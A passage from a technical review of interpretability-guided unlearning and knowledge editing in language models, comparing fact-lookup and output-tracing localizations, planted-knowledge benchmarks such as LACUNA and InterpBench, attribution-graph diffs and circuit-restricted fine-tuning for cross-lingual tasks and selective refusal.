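However, when Guo and colleagues plotted all the localizations, training everything, all the MLPs, random MLPs or random components was competitive with editing the lookup layers. The result therefore does not show that an editor has to find those layers. It is stronger evidence that causal tracing identified a bad place to edit than that the lookup layers are a uniquely good one. Restricting causal tracing to MLP layers did not help, so its weakness here isn't simply due to selecting attention heads.

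The test also worked on only one of the tasks. After an edit that changed a whole sport to golf, every model relearned completely. This is unsurprising, because someone told that half of the players play basketball could guess that the others do too. After the CounterFact edits, no model recovered more than 7 percent. Those facts are unrelated, so retraining on one gives no hint about another, and a low figure could mean that the facts are gone or that the retraining was too weak to bring them back.

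In the first version, Guo and colleagues used a smaller test, retraining the models on only two athletes. One comparison covers models trained to unlearn the sports of 16 athletes. The output-tracing models had unlearned very little, and before retraining they still gave the right sport for 89 to 94 percent of these athletes. After retraining, they gave the right sport for all 16, while the models with lookup edits and those with no localization stayed near the guessing rate of 33 percent.

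### Looking for the old sport inside the model

If an edit only blocks extraction, the old sport should still be readable from the activations. Guo and colleagues trained probes on athletes whose sports they had not edited, then applied them to the edited athletes. After the output-tracing edits, the probes detected the original sport in some early layers for nearly all the edited athletes. After the lookup edits, the probes detected the original sport least often, and they detected the new sport earlier in the network than with any other localization.

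Part of this follows from the order of the layers. Layer 8 is computed before layer 20, so an edit to layer 20 can't change the activations at layer 8, and a probe there will find the old sport however well the edit works. Only edits to layers 2 to 8 could pass the test at that layer, and the choice of those layers also relied on probes for the same property. The result is still relevant to someone worried about an attacker who can read activations, because the information is available after a late edit, but it is weaker as independent support for the lookup account.

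The lookup edit had a clearer advantage in Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B than in Gemma-2-9B, where training all the MLPs, random MLPs or the whole model gave competitive probe results.

Guo and colleagues also tried an attack that worked without changing the weights. They added adjustable vectors to the end of the prompt, trained them to recover the old answers for half of the edited facts, and tested them on the other half. This mostly failed with every localization, except on the athlete facts in Gemma-2-9B. There, the vectors raised recall of the old sport above 60 percent after output-tracing edits, but recall stayed below 40 percent after lookup edits and after edits that trained all the MLPs or the whole model.

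### Smaller edits, weaker removal

Training may change some weights a lot and others hardly at all, so edits can differ in size even when the number of trainable weights is the same. Guo and colleagues therefore also trained an on/off mask over the individual weights in each localization, which set some weights to zero and left the rest unchanged. They varied the cut-off for zeroing a weight so that they could compare edits of the same size.

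For basketball, the masks guided by attribution patching and causal tracing brought recall in the original format to zero with far fewer weights than the lookup mask needed, but only the lookup mask also removed the answer from multiple choice. *Robust Unlearning via Mechanistic Localizations* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024), a workshop version of the research, had already reported that automated methods led to smaller but much less robust edits. Choosing the location that needed the fewest changes would therefore have been a poor way to decide where to edit.

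The lowest recall isn't always the best result. For the 16 athletes, the causal tracing mask lowered recall in the original format to 0 percent, while masking the lookup layers or components chosen from the whole model lowered it to about 33 percent, the rate for guessing among three sports. A model that never names the right sport has learned to avoid it for these athletes, whereas recall of about 33 percent looks more like missing knowledge.

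### Does output tracing select the extraction stage?

Guo and colleagues explain their results by the fact that output tracing favors components with large individual effects on the answer. A few components extract the fact and write directly to the answer, while the lookup is spread across many MLP layers. Suppose an extracting head changes the logit difference by 2, and eight lookup layers change it by 0.3 each. The lookup layers have a larger combined effect, 2.4, but a ranking of individual components puts the head first. Training that head would stop the usual prompt from retrieving the athlete's sport, but the sport would still be available in the model's representation of the athlete's name.

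To check this, they measured how much of each mechanism the localizations contained for the 16 CounterFact facts. The table converts their parameter counts into MLP layers. Its last row repeats the multiple-choice results for Gemma-2-9B.

| | Attribution patching | Causal tracing | Fact lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction heads, share of weights | 50% | 30% | 0% |
| Extraction MLP layers, out of 10 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
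| Lookup MLP layers, out of 11 | 1 | 4 | 11 |
| Old answer in multiple choice | 0.944 | 0.481 | 0.295 |

Attribution patching fits the explanation well, since it included 60 percent of the weights in the extraction MLPs and 9.1 percent of those in the lookup MLPs. Causal tracing does not fit, because it slightly favoured the lookup stage, with 36.4 percent of the lookup weights and 30 percent of the extraction weights. Choosing 11 of the 42 MLP layers at random would include about 26 percent of each on average, which is not far from the causal tracing results.

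The multiple-choice scores fall as the number of lookup layers rises, which suggests that an edit's success depends on reaching these layers, though the comparison includes only three localizations. Training every MLP layer also covers the whole lookup stage, but it left the old answer at 0.390, so what else an edit changes may matter too.

Gemma-2-9B may be a poor model for testing the explanation. Guo and colleagues compared the scores that each method gives to MLP layers. Attribution patching gave higher scores to later layers in all three models. Causal tracing did the same in Gemma-7B and, on CounterFact, in Llama-3-8B, but in Gemma-2-9B it gave high scores to several lookup layers. The explanation may therefore hold for causal tracing only in some models.

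About a third of the weights that each output-tracing method selected belong to neither the lookup nor the extraction mechanism, so an account based on those two mechanisms does not cover them. If the localizations are exactly equal in size, the share is 35 percent for attribution patching and 36 percent for causal tracing.

Guo and colleagues also counted where the trained masks switched weights off, using masks of about 6 million weights. They report that output tracing and the unlocalized mask changed a higher proportion of the extraction weights than of the lookup weights. For the MLP layers this is true, but only just:

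| Localization | Extraction heads masked | Extraction MLPs masked | Lookup MLPs masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.60% | 0.14% | 0.12% |
| Causal tracing | 0.11% | 0.15% | 0.13% |
| All MLPs | 0% | 0.13% | 0.15% |
| No localization | 1.3% | 0.12% | 0.10% |

Differences of 0.02 percentage points can hardly explain why one edit still works when the format changes and another doesn't. The extraction heads show a real difference for attribution patching and the unlocalized mask. For causal tracing, the mask changed a smaller share of these heads than of either group of MLP layers.

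These percentages are also shares of each whole mechanism, including layers that the mask could not change. If the masks used the localizations in the earlier table, the attribution patching mask could change only one lookup layer. It switched off about 1.35 percent of the weights in that layer, more than five times the 0.24 percent it switched off in the six extraction layers it could change. For causal tracing, the same calculation gives 0.35 percent for lookup and 0.48 percent for extraction. So the choice of components, at least for attribution patching, supports the explanation much better than the masks do.

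### What else set the lookup layers apart

In the first version, Guo and colleagues call the lookup localization "manual", but once they had decided to look for a lookup stage, little of the work needed a person. A script could train a probe at every layer and find where accuracy rises fastest, or run both rounds of path patching and apply the threshold of 0.02. The earlier hand analyses contributed the idea that such a stage exists and that MLP layers carry it out. The results therefore support measuring the right intermediate step, but they can't show that people choose better than software.

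For CounterFact, hand tracing differs less from output tracing than the names suggest. The second round of path patching measures the final logit difference, as attribution patching does, but counts only the part of a layer's effect that passes through the extraction mechanism. An automated method with this restriction might have found the same layers.

Depth is another possible explanation. All the lookup layers for the athletes lie between layers 2 and 8, and those for CounterFact in Gemma-2-9B lie in the first 18 of 42 layers, whereas the random MLP baseline draws from the whole network. A more demanding baseline would train an equally large block of early MLP layers, chosen without probes or patching. If that did as well, people could edit early MLP layers without tracing first.

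Other evidence suggests that edits near the end of a network remove knowledge poorly. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) reports disappointing unlearning when training changed only the last two layers, although the gradients there were large. A method that ranks layers by gradient size could therefore select these layers. This result supports avoiding the end of the network, which is a much weaker recommendation than training the layers where a probe's accuracy rises.

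Excluding attention heads from the lookup stage was an assumption. Unlike in Pythia, some heads after layer 2 affected how well a probe could read the sport. Guo and colleagues left them out because heads may have other functions, such as joining the parts of a name, and because earlier studies had attributed the lookup mainly to MLP layers. They did not test a localization that added these heads.

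*AI Engram* (2026) reports that, in Llama-3.2-1B, changing only the query and key weights of attention and one of the matrices in each MLP layer removed a set of facts as well overall as changing every type of weight. Changing only the other weights almost completely failed to remove them. The facts came from TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, and the model learned them in a short extra round of training, so they may not be stored where facts from ordinary pretraining are. The experiment also changed attention and MLP weights together, so it doesn't show what attention contributes by itself.

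### Criticism and later evidence

No other group appears to have repeated the comparison with the same localizations. The closest challenge comes from *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, in which Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ran controlled experiments on whether restricting an update to particular weights helps to remove knowledge. They conclude that the usual assumption that it helps does not hold, and that the location of the weights does not by itself indicate whether removal will be effective.

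This can be reconciled with the basketball results. Training all the MLPs or the whole model also removed most of the multiple-choice answers, so training any of several quite different sets of weights can have this effect. Guo and colleagues suggest using unlearning to test interpretability methods. But if many locations pass the test, a failure is more informative than a success, provided the training itself worked.

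Knowing where traces of a fact remain may not be enough either. Guo and colleagues mention a study in which Yihuai Hong and others directed unlearning at the MLP layers that held such traces. They found no practical method that removed the traces without being given their exact locations in advance. Similarly, *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) reports a controlled experiment in which researchers could accurately identify where they had injected knowledge, but this did not predict which intervention would work better. The best choice of weights also changed with the training objective and the type of information.

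Researchers have had more success with MLP locations in models that handle images as well as text. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) combined causal tracing with weight transplants and an analysis of interference, and found that the MLP layers these methods identified were important for removing one person's identity without affecting others. It treats causal tracing as evidence that a layer is involved and uses the other tests to check whether the layer's weights store the identity. Other work still infers storage directly from involvement. *ZeroUnlearn* (2026) ran causal tracing on 1,000 prompts and chose the layers with the largest effects as the place to unlearn.

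The advantage of a traced location may also be limited to factual knowledge. Training can move a mechanism, so that a circuit found beforehand no longer describes the model once the edit is under way. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) reports that MLP circuits resisted this movement in its experiments. It suggests that this is why studies of editing and unlearning, which mostly concern facts, find that traced locations do far better than random ones, while its own results on other training tasks show no such large advantage. This hypothesis is a reason for caution about applying the sports results to a behaviour that depends mainly on attention.

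Even with the right layers, some models may be harder to edit than others. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and training methods fixed and changed only the model. With all three unlearning methods tested, models that represented the unwanted and wanted knowledge more separately lost less of what they were supposed to keep. If the neurons that help retrieve "basketball" for Michael Jordan also help retrieve "baseball" for Babe Ruth, training the lookup layers will put both at risk. Guo and colleagues rely on the training loss on other facts to limit this damage, and they did not measure how much the athletes' representations overlap.

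## Do the methods find knowledge whose location is known in advance?

Ordinary training leaves no record of where a model stores a fact, and Boglioni and colleagues point out that using one attribution method to grade another is circular. Suppose a researcher runs causal tracing on the athlete prompt and treats the ten highest-scoring components as the place where the model stores "basketball". Attribution patching would score well if it found nine of the ten, but both methods may have picked heads that only pass the sport along. In that case, a probe that correctly identified the lookup layers would score poorly.

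Hand-traced circuits, which also rely on patching, and successful edits don't provide an independent reference either. Yihuai Hong and others came closer in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025). They identified vectors in the weights of two open models that seemed to encode particular concepts. To check, they ablated the vectors, which removed the associated knowledge. Existing unlearning methods hardly changed the vectors. This is better evidence than agreement between two attribution methods, but it doesn't rule out that the model also stores knowledge of the concept elsewhere.

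Several groups have instead decided where the knowledge will go before the model learns it.

### Planting one sentence at a time

The second matrix of an MLP layer consists of many vectors, one for each neuron. The layer's output is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation:

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, trained models to memorize sentences in known subsets of these vectors. They used 156 sentences defining things that became popular in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and four models trained on older text. For each sentence, they took a fresh copy of the model, picked a random 1 percent of the vectors across all layers, and trained only those vectors until the model had memorized the sentence. In a harder version, they trained only 0.1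 percent.

A localization method then has to pick out the neurons that belong to the trained vectors:

recall = trained neurons that the method picks / all trained neurons

The researchers compared five automated methods. Zero-out switches off one neuron at a time and measures how much worse the model does on the sentence. Integrated gradients is the score behind knowledge neurons. Activations multiplies the size of a neuron's activation by the length of its vector. Slimming and Hard Concrete are learned masks, and Hard Concrete also pushes each gate towards fully open or fully closed. The table gives recall in percent for Pythia 6.9B, but the researchers did not report Zero-out results for that model.

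| Method | 1% trained, 1% picked | 1% trained, 5% picked | 0.1% trained, 0.1% picked | 0.1% trained, 0.5% picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 36.8 | 76.4 | 46.4 | 82.3 |
| Slimming | 39.9 | 66.5 | 48.5 | 71.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 12.8 | 27.2 | 29.3 | 39.6 |
| Activations | 7.9 | 27.3 | 34.0 | 59.5 |
| Random | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Every method did far better than chance, and the learned masks did best. But high recall came with many wrong picks. When 1 percent of the neurons had been trained and Hard Concrete picked 5 percent, it found 76.4 percent of the trained ones, so only about 15 percent of its picks were right. Recall may also understate how well the methods work, because the model may not need every trained neuron. Chang and colleagues suspect this is less of a problem when only 0.1 percent of the neurons are trained, because each has to store more of the sentence.

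Chang and colleagues also tested the methods on text that the models had memorized in pretraining. For each Pythia model, they collected 505 passages that it could continue almost word for word, then switched off the neurons that a method picked for one passage. In Pythia 6.9B, switching off the 0.5 percent of neurons that Hard Concrete chose in nearly every layer lowered accuracy on the target passage by 57.7 percentage points and on the other passages by 14.7. With integrated gradients, the drops were 32.3 and 4.9 points. In GPT-2 XL, switching off the neurons chosen for one postal address also affected other addresses. They leave open whether the method picked the wrong neurons or the model uses the same ones for related passages.

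The paper reports that both tests rank the five methods in the same order. This is mostly true, but in the two larger models, Activations beat integrated gradients at finding the trained vectors when only 0.1 percent had been trained. The deletion test also favours learned masks, because they are trained to identify neurons the model can do without and the test grades them by switching neurons off. The injection test doesn't have this bias, so the learned masks' lead there is stronger evidence that they find the right neurons.

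### Training a circuit into a small model

InterpBench plants a computation instead of a sentence. Its builders start with a small program, written as a graph of steps, and assign each step to a component of a small transformer. They then train the transformer by a method called strict interchange intervention training, which has three aims:

1. The transformer should give the program's answers.
2. Replacing a circuit component's activation with one from another input should change the answer exactly as replacing the matching step's value would change the program's.
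3. Replacing the activation of any component outside the circuit should leave the answer unchanged.

For example, one step of a program might check whether two letters match, and the next might output "yes" or "no". Patching the component for the first step from a run where the letters differ into a run where they match should change the answer from "yes" to "no". Training only on the answers wouldn't guarantee this, because the model could compare the letters somewhere else.

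The result is a set of models whose circuits are known at the level of components. Tests on these models showed that faithfulness scores sometimes rank the worse of two circuits higher. However, the training defines a component's role by the effect of patching it, so the models are unusually well suited to patching-based methods and have little of the self-repair that hides components in pretrained models. They are also small and run short algorithms, so testing a method on them can't show whether it would find a stored fact.

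### LACUNA

Boglioni and colleagues built LACUNA to test unlearning in open OLMo language models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They started with 1,200 invented people, each with details such as an email address, a birth city, a phone number and a driver's licence number. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5 percent of the model's weights, with no overlap between groups. The weights are single numbers scattered through the attention and MLP parts of all but the last two layers.

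They then continued the model's pretraining on a mixture of ordinary text, texts about the invented people, and questions and answers about them. Ordinary text could change every weight. For a text about someone in group g, the training step for weight i was:

gradient used = mᵢ × ordinary gradient

where mᵢ is 1 if the weight belongs to group g and 0 otherwise. A text about a person in group 2 could therefore change only group 2's weights. The software still had to calculate the gradient for every weight before discarding most of it. To save memory, the researchers packed the masks for all the groups into one 32-bit number per weight.

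Three groups of weights hold the details to forget and three hold the details to keep, so the target is 15 percent of the eligible weights. The researchers briefly trained the model's last two layers to answer questions, then dropped anyone whose details the model could not reproduce. For each of the four kinds of detail, they selected 100 people to forget and 100 to keep. The model's scores on general benchmarks stayed close to those before the extra training.

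They tested three existing unlearning methods:

- **SimNPO** treats the details as negative examples and can change any weight.
- **MemFlex** uses gradients to find modules where the details to forget and the details to keep pull the weights in different directions, then trains only those modules.
- **AlphaEdit**, a descendant of ROME and MEMIT, edits the second MLP matrix in chosen layers, while trying to leave the outputs for other knowledge unchanged.

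AlphaEdit belongs to the family of methods that use causal tracing, but Boglioni and colleagues did not run a trace. They edited layers 4 to 8 because earlier findings favoured early-to-middle layers. For comparison, they added an oracle that is given the location of the 15 percent and changes only that part. The oracle raises the model's error on the details to forget and lowers it on the details to keep.

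Boglioni and colleagues measure precision by the area under the curve (AUC), as in the ACDC comparison. Here the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen target weight scores higher than a randomly chosen weight outside the target. A weight's score can be the size of its change, how far that change reverses the one made when the knowledge was planted, or another of several measures. For each method, they report the AUC from whichever measure gives the best result.

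The table shows the results for email addresses in the 7-billion-parameter model. The middle columns give the share of tokens the model still got right. MMLU is the general exam used earlier.

| Method | AUC | Details to forget | Details to keep | Change in MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 37.1% | 69.2% | +0.2 points |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 1.6% | 100% | −1.5 points |
| SimNPO | 0.512 | 9.8% | 100% | −28.8 points |
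| Oracle | 0.911 | 1.6% | 100% | −1.5 points |

Across both models and all four kinds of detail, the existing methods had an AUC between 0.500 and 0.516, close to the 0.5 expected from changing weights without regard to the target. The oracle could change only the target weights, but its AUC was between 0.910 and 0.915 rather than 1, presumably because some target weights didn't change. If 17 percent of them had stayed the same, tying with the weights outside the target, the AUC would be 0.83 + 0.17/2 = 0.915.

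MemFlex matched the oracle in the last three columns but missed the target completely. However, the table overstates how well the model retained the details it was meant to keep. After MemFlex, the model still ranked the right tokens first, but its probability for the whole answer was close to zero, compared with 99.9 percent after the oracle.

### What LACUNA's precision score can detect

The low AUCs don't show that these methods chose the wrong layers. Because Boglioni and colleagues scattered the target at random, target weights make up about the same share of every large component. They are about 15 percent of the weights in layers 4 to 8, and the same would be true of layers 20 to 24. A method that selects whole components therefore can't do better than chance on this test, even if it is good at finding the layers that store ordinary facts. Boglioni and colleagues also measured precision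 within just the components that AlphaEdit and MemFlex could edit, and it was no higher.

LACUNA also measures which weights an unlearning method changed, whereas Chang and colleagues directly tested how well attribution methods locate the knowledge. A method might score the target weights highly and still change others in training. The LACUNA experiments didn't include learned masks, attribution patching or causal tracing on the planted models, so the low AUCs don't contradict the much better recall in the injection test.

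In early trials, the researchers confined each group to whole attention heads and MLP neurons, still chosen at random, which would have suited component-level methods better. The model memorized the details about equally well, but the researchers chose single weights because that design makes no assumptions about a model's architecture.

### Whether hitting the target makes removal last

To test whether the details were gone, Boglioni and colleagues retrained the unlearned models to answer questions about other invented people, whom the models had memorized but had not been trained to forget or retain. They then asked for each of the 100 forgotten details 200 times and counted how many appeared in an answer at least once. This method resembles the relearning test, but the retraining uses none of the removed facts.

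Many email addresses came back after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, some after SimNPO, and the fewest after the oracle. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the addresses that leaked after SimNPO and after the oracle largely belonged to the same people, so some may be harder to remove. Boglioni and colleagues take the oracle's results as evidence that precise changes erase knowledge instead of hiding it.

Missing the target doesn't always leave the knowledge recoverable. For phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the oracle did, with an AUC barely above chance. However, SimNPO also lowered the larger model's MMLU score by 25 to 31 points, so general damage may have made recovery harder. MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the larger model.

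The comparison also changes two things at once, because the oracle differs from the other methods in both location and training objective. A fairer test would apply the oracle's objective to another random 15 percent of the weights, but Boglioni and colleagues don't report one. The oracle also has an advantage in preserving knowledge, because the details to keep are in weights it can't change. Nobody could arrange this for facts a model has already learned.

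### The same unlearning in the right and wrong places

Lee and colleagues ran the kind of control that LACUNA lacks. They used TOFU's questions about invented authors and two models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, and planted knowledge as follows:

1. Train the whole model on the 90 percent of the questions that it should keep.
2. Choose a random 10 percent of the MLP vectors and train only these on the other questions.
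3. Unlearn those questions by changing either the same vectors or an equally large random set from outside them.

The model from step 1 never saw the questions to forget, so it shows what perfect unlearning would look like. Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with five random seeds and four unlearning methods. WGA directly lowers the probability of the answers to those questions, and NPO treats the answers as negative examples. DPO does the same as NPO but also trains the model to prefer versions of "I don't know". RMU disturbs the model's internal activations on the questions to forget.

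An unlearning method can increase forgetting just by damaging the model more, so the researchers compared the methods on the full trade-off between forgetting and retention. They mixed the weights from before and after unlearning in steps of 5 percent, measured both at each step, and calculated the area under the resulting curve, where a larger area means a better trade-off.

| Unlearning method | Llama, target vectors | Llama, other vectors | OLMo, target vectors | OLMo, other vectors |
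|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

The target vectors did better in four of the eight comparisons. On a second measure, how well the model has forgotten once its general performance has fallen by 5 percent, they did better in five of eight. None of the 16 differences was statistically significant (all p-values were above 0.3). With only five seeds, a small advantage is still possible, but a large one is unlikely.

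Perfect knowledge of the location made so little difference that imperfect localizations were unlikely to help. In a separate test on the same two models, without planting, the researchers picked 10 percent of the vectors using three existing methods, Activations, MemFlex and WAGLE (another gradient-based score). Randomly chosen vectors gave better results than all three on both measures.

None of the unlearning objectives specify what the weights should become, so they might be too indirect to benefit from the right location. To check this, Lee and colleagues also trained each MLP layer's output to match that of the model from step 1. Changing the other vectors reproduced those outputs about as well as changing the target vectors.

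The sum at the start of this section suggests how. Suppose two neurons respond to an author's name, with activations of 2 and 1. The first neuron's planted vector adds 3 to the old answer's logit for each unit of activation, so it contributes 6. Setting this vector to zero removes the contribution. Changing the second neuron's vector so that it contributes −6 has the same effect on the output but leaves the planted vector in place. This second edit would be obfuscation in Boglioni and colleagues' sense, and the old answer could return if further training undid it.

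Lee and colleagues' measures can't distinguish these two cases, because they score the model right after unlearning, without retraining it. Their results show that editing the right vectors doesn't improve the trade-off between forgetting the targeted knowledge and keeping the rest. LACUNA suggests, without a proper control, that editing the right weights may make removal last longer. Both could be true. Retraining Lee and colleagues' two kinds of edited model on half of the forgotten questions would settle this.

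Neither study contradicts the evidence for editing the lookup layers. The target vectors and the random alternatives both spanned all the layers, so Lee and colleagues compared vectors within the same layers, not early layers with late ones. Changing another vector in a lookup layer can cancel what that layer writes before other components read it, which a change near the end of the network can't do.

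### A known edit in an attribution graph

An edit also puts a known change into a model. *Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) used such changes to interpret attribution graphs, a newer kind of automatically built circuit. To build one, software first replaces the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, a separately trained network that imitates their outputs using many features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to something recognizable, such as mentions of Paris. The graph shows which features were active on a prompt and how much each contributed directly to later features and to the answer. Error nodes represent what the transcoder fails to imitate.

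Friedman and Song used MEMIT to edit MLP layers 3 to 10 of Gemma 2 2B so that the model would place the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris. They built attribution graphs before and after the edit, using the same transcoder, and looked for features that had appeared or disappeared. The highest-ranked feature to disappear was a layer 18 feature that promotes French words, and the highest-ranked to appear was a layer 20 feature that responds to "in Rome, Italy". Other features that appeared or disappeared concerned the French Revolution and Roman mythology, so the edit had changed more than the city's name.

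In this example, the known change was in layers 3 to 10, but the features that disappeared were mostly in layers 15 to 25 at the last token. New features did appear in layers 7 to 10 at the end of the subject, where MEMIT writes, but they did not rank highest. Someone who followed the top-ranked features would have looked for the change well after the layers where it was made. Some features in the edited layers also appeared across many unrelated edits and had no clear meaning. Friedman and Song suggest discounting them because they probably reflect the editing method rather than the fact. However, they may be among the best clues in the graph for finding which weights changed.

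Comparing two graphs also flags too many features. Across 500 edits, 94.4 percent of the features in the edited model's graph counted as new. Friedman and Song therefore kept only features whose activation changed by more than the 99th percentile of changes on prompts about similar, unedited subjects. This left 14.0 percent of the graph on the new answer's side and 3.2 percent on the old answer's side.

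They tested the selected features on 24 edits by patching them in the unedited model. Setting the top 5 percent of new features together raised the new answer's logit by 9.98 relative to the average token. The same number of features chosen only for their influence in the graph raised it by 5.90. The two sets suppressed the old answer about equally (−42.4 and −41.3), but with the 99 percent filter, features chosen by influence alone suppressed it more (−35.3 against −24.8). Knowing about the edit therefore helped find features that produce the new answer, but did not clearly help find those that support the old one, which matter more for unlearning.

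The edit is also a weaker reference than planted knowledge because it shows where the weights changed but not where the model had stored "Paris". The transcoder was trained on the original model and describes the edited one less well. The share of the graph's influence that passes through features instead of error nodes fell by about 0.3 on edited prompts but hardly changed on unedited facts.

### Is planted knowledge like ordinary knowledge?

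In ordinary training, every text can change every weight, and the model can store a fact wherever that is easiest. All the experiments that plant knowledge in language models restrict which weights the texts can change. LACUNA shows that models memorized more of the invented details without this restriction. With only 1 or 2 percent of the weights per group, neither model memorized them to a usable degree. Lee and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings apply to models trained without restrictions. They chose 10 percent of the weights partly because the model then learned the questions about as well as it did with all its weights.

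The random choice of weights may matter more than their number. If ordinary facts are concentrated in early-to-middle MLP layers at the end of a name, scattering new ones over the whole network removes the pattern that causal tracing and probes detect. Other evidence suggests that some memories are scattered. Chang and colleagues found that switching off neurons spread over 47 layers of GPT-2 XL erased a memorized passage more effectively than switching off the same number in one layer. Layer 1 was an exception, but switching off its neurons also damaged the other passages. The model repeats these passages word for word, and it may store them differently from a fact that it can express in many ways.

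Planting also controls only where new information is written. To answer a question about an invented person, the model still needs attention heads, and many of their weights lie outside the target. A method that finds these heads would be marked wrong, even though the model uses them to answer.

None of these experiments tests a location that people found by hand. LACUNA would suit such a test poorly, because tracing identifies components and LACUNA's target is single weights spread through all of them. InterpBench is better suited, because its circuits consist of whole components with known roles, and an analyst could work on a model without seeing the program behind it. For factual recall, one could plant some facts in the MLP layers of an early block and others in a late block, then test whether analysts and software can identify which block holds each fact. Applying unlearning to each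 block and then retraining the model would also show whether choosing the right block makes the removal last.

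## When has an automatically found location been a good enough guide?

Interventions at locations chosen by software have a poor record of removing facts. But researchers also use these locations for other jobs, such as teaching a model a task in another language or making it refuse certain requests, and several report that the location helped. Two comparisons show whether it did. The search was unnecessary if the same intervention works on random components of equal size, and restricting the change was unnecessary if the intervention works on the whole model without extra damage.

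### Teaching a task in a new language

Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, taught Llama 3.2 1B to judge the sentiment of texts in Acehnese, Buginese, Javanese and Minangkabau, for which little training data exists. They first used software to find the attention heads that do this in Indonesian. The software splits each head's activation into an average over a balanced set of texts and the current text's deviation from it. It then estimates how much of the deviation reaches a later target, β, and scores it as:

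score = (β · v) / |v|

Here v is the output vector of the correct label minus the average output vector of the other labels, so a positive score means the head pushes the output towards the correct label. The search starts at the output, keeps the highest-scoring heads, then looks for heads that feed into those. After pruning, an average of 63 of the model's 512 heads remained. The researchers trained only these heads and the normalization weights, about 2.4 percent of the model, on 25 to 100 examples in each new language.

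The circuit's heads mattered for the original task. Replacing them with averages lowered accuracy in Indonesian by 53 percent, compared with 14 percent for the same number of random heads outside the circuit. But training those random heads worked almost as well as training the circuit.

| Accuracy (%) | Before training | Circuit heads | Random other heads | Whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, new languages | 49.8 | 54.4 | 53.6 | 55.3 |
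| Sentiment, Indonesian | 73.5 | 69.5 | 70.3 | 62.4 |
| Emotion, Indonesian | 41.3 | 40.2 | 36.1 | 6.1 |
| Topic of a text | 51.3 | 69.3 | 64.3 | 12.2 |

In the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, training either set of heads gave a score of 58.7 percent in the new languages, although the random heads had almost no role in the original task. Nur'aini and colleagues use the term recruitment for this ability of heads with little part in a task to learn to do it. The circuit kept a lead of three to four points on emotion in both models, but its lead on topics disappeared in the larger one. The topic scores rose well above their starting point with either set of heads, so they partly reflect something learned in training, perhaps how to answer with a label.

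Without the search, 63 heads drawn at random from the whole model would include about 8 from the circuit. A random draw would probably have worked about as well in the new languages.

The comparison with training the whole model favours the circuit much more, but the researchers used the same learning rate for both instead of tuning it for each. On a harder task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, training all of Qwen2.5 0.5B lowered accuracy in the new languages from 62.6 to 39.5 percent. When training lowers accuracy on the task it is meant to teach, something other than the choice of location has probably gone wrong. On the same task, training heads outside the circuit gave slightly higher accuracy on average than training the circuit, at 64.5 percent against 63.5.

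### Refusing harmful requests

Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, wanted models to refuse harmful requests of five kinds (crime, hate, health, legal and sexual) while still answering harmless ones. They ran EAP-IG on harmful prompts followed by the start of either a refusal or a compliant answer. They then kept the 15 or 20 percent of columns in the second MLP matrices with the highest scores, which make up less than 5 percent of the model's weights. Changing only these columns, they trained one copy of the model to refuse the harmful prompts and another to comply, and combined the two:

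new weights = original weights + α × (refusing copy − complying copy)

They tuned α, the strength of the edit, for each model and kind of request. For comparison, they applied the same method to all the columns, and to an equal number of the lowest-scoring columns. The table shows their results averaged over the five kinds of request. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful prompts that the model refused, followed by the percentage of harmless prompts that it refused.

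| Model | Unedited | All columns | Lowest-scoring columns | Highest-scoring columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.8 / 1.2 | 65.0 / 8.3 | 44.7 / 1.3 | 65.0 / 5.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 22.6 / 0.4 | 65.9 / 5.2 | 65.4 / 8.2 | 69.0 / 5.6 |

Kasliwal and colleagues emphasize the result for crime in Llama. Editing all the columns made the model refuse 15.4 percent of harmless prompts, and editing only the selected ones reduced this to 2.6 percent, with little change in refusals of harmful prompts. But crime accounts for almost all of the average advantage of editing only the selected columns in Llama. Across the other four categories, the model refused 59.8 percent of harmful prompts and 6.5 percent of harmless ones with all the columns edited, compared with 60.4 and 6.3 percent with only the selected ones edited. The experiments also used a single random seed, so small differences could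 be due to chance.

In Llama, editing the low-scoring columns did about 20 points worse on harmful prompts than editing the high-scoring ones. In Gemma, the gap was under 4 points. The researchers tuned α for the high-scoring columns and reused it for the low-scoring ones. In Llama, the low-scoring edit hardly increased refusals of harmless prompts, so it may have been too weak, and a larger α might have closed some of the gap.

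Neither comparison uses a random selection. The lowest-scoring columns may be unusually inactive, and if so, random columns would be a harder test of the attribution scores. For the whole model, Kasliwal and colleagues report that a version using LoRA was less selective at similar rates of harmful refusal.

The edits carried over to unfamiliar prompts. On WildJailbreak, a collection of requests phrased to get around a model's safeguards, Llama's refusal rate rose from 32 percent to between 53 and 92 percent, depending on the edit. The edits also affected categories other than their own. The edit for crime raised refusals on a set of legal prompts from 65 to 100 percent. This is consistent with the overlap between the locations. On average, 57 percent of the columns selected for either of two categories were selected for both, compared with about 11 percent if a fifth of the columns were picked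 at random for each category.

### Attribution after a successful edit

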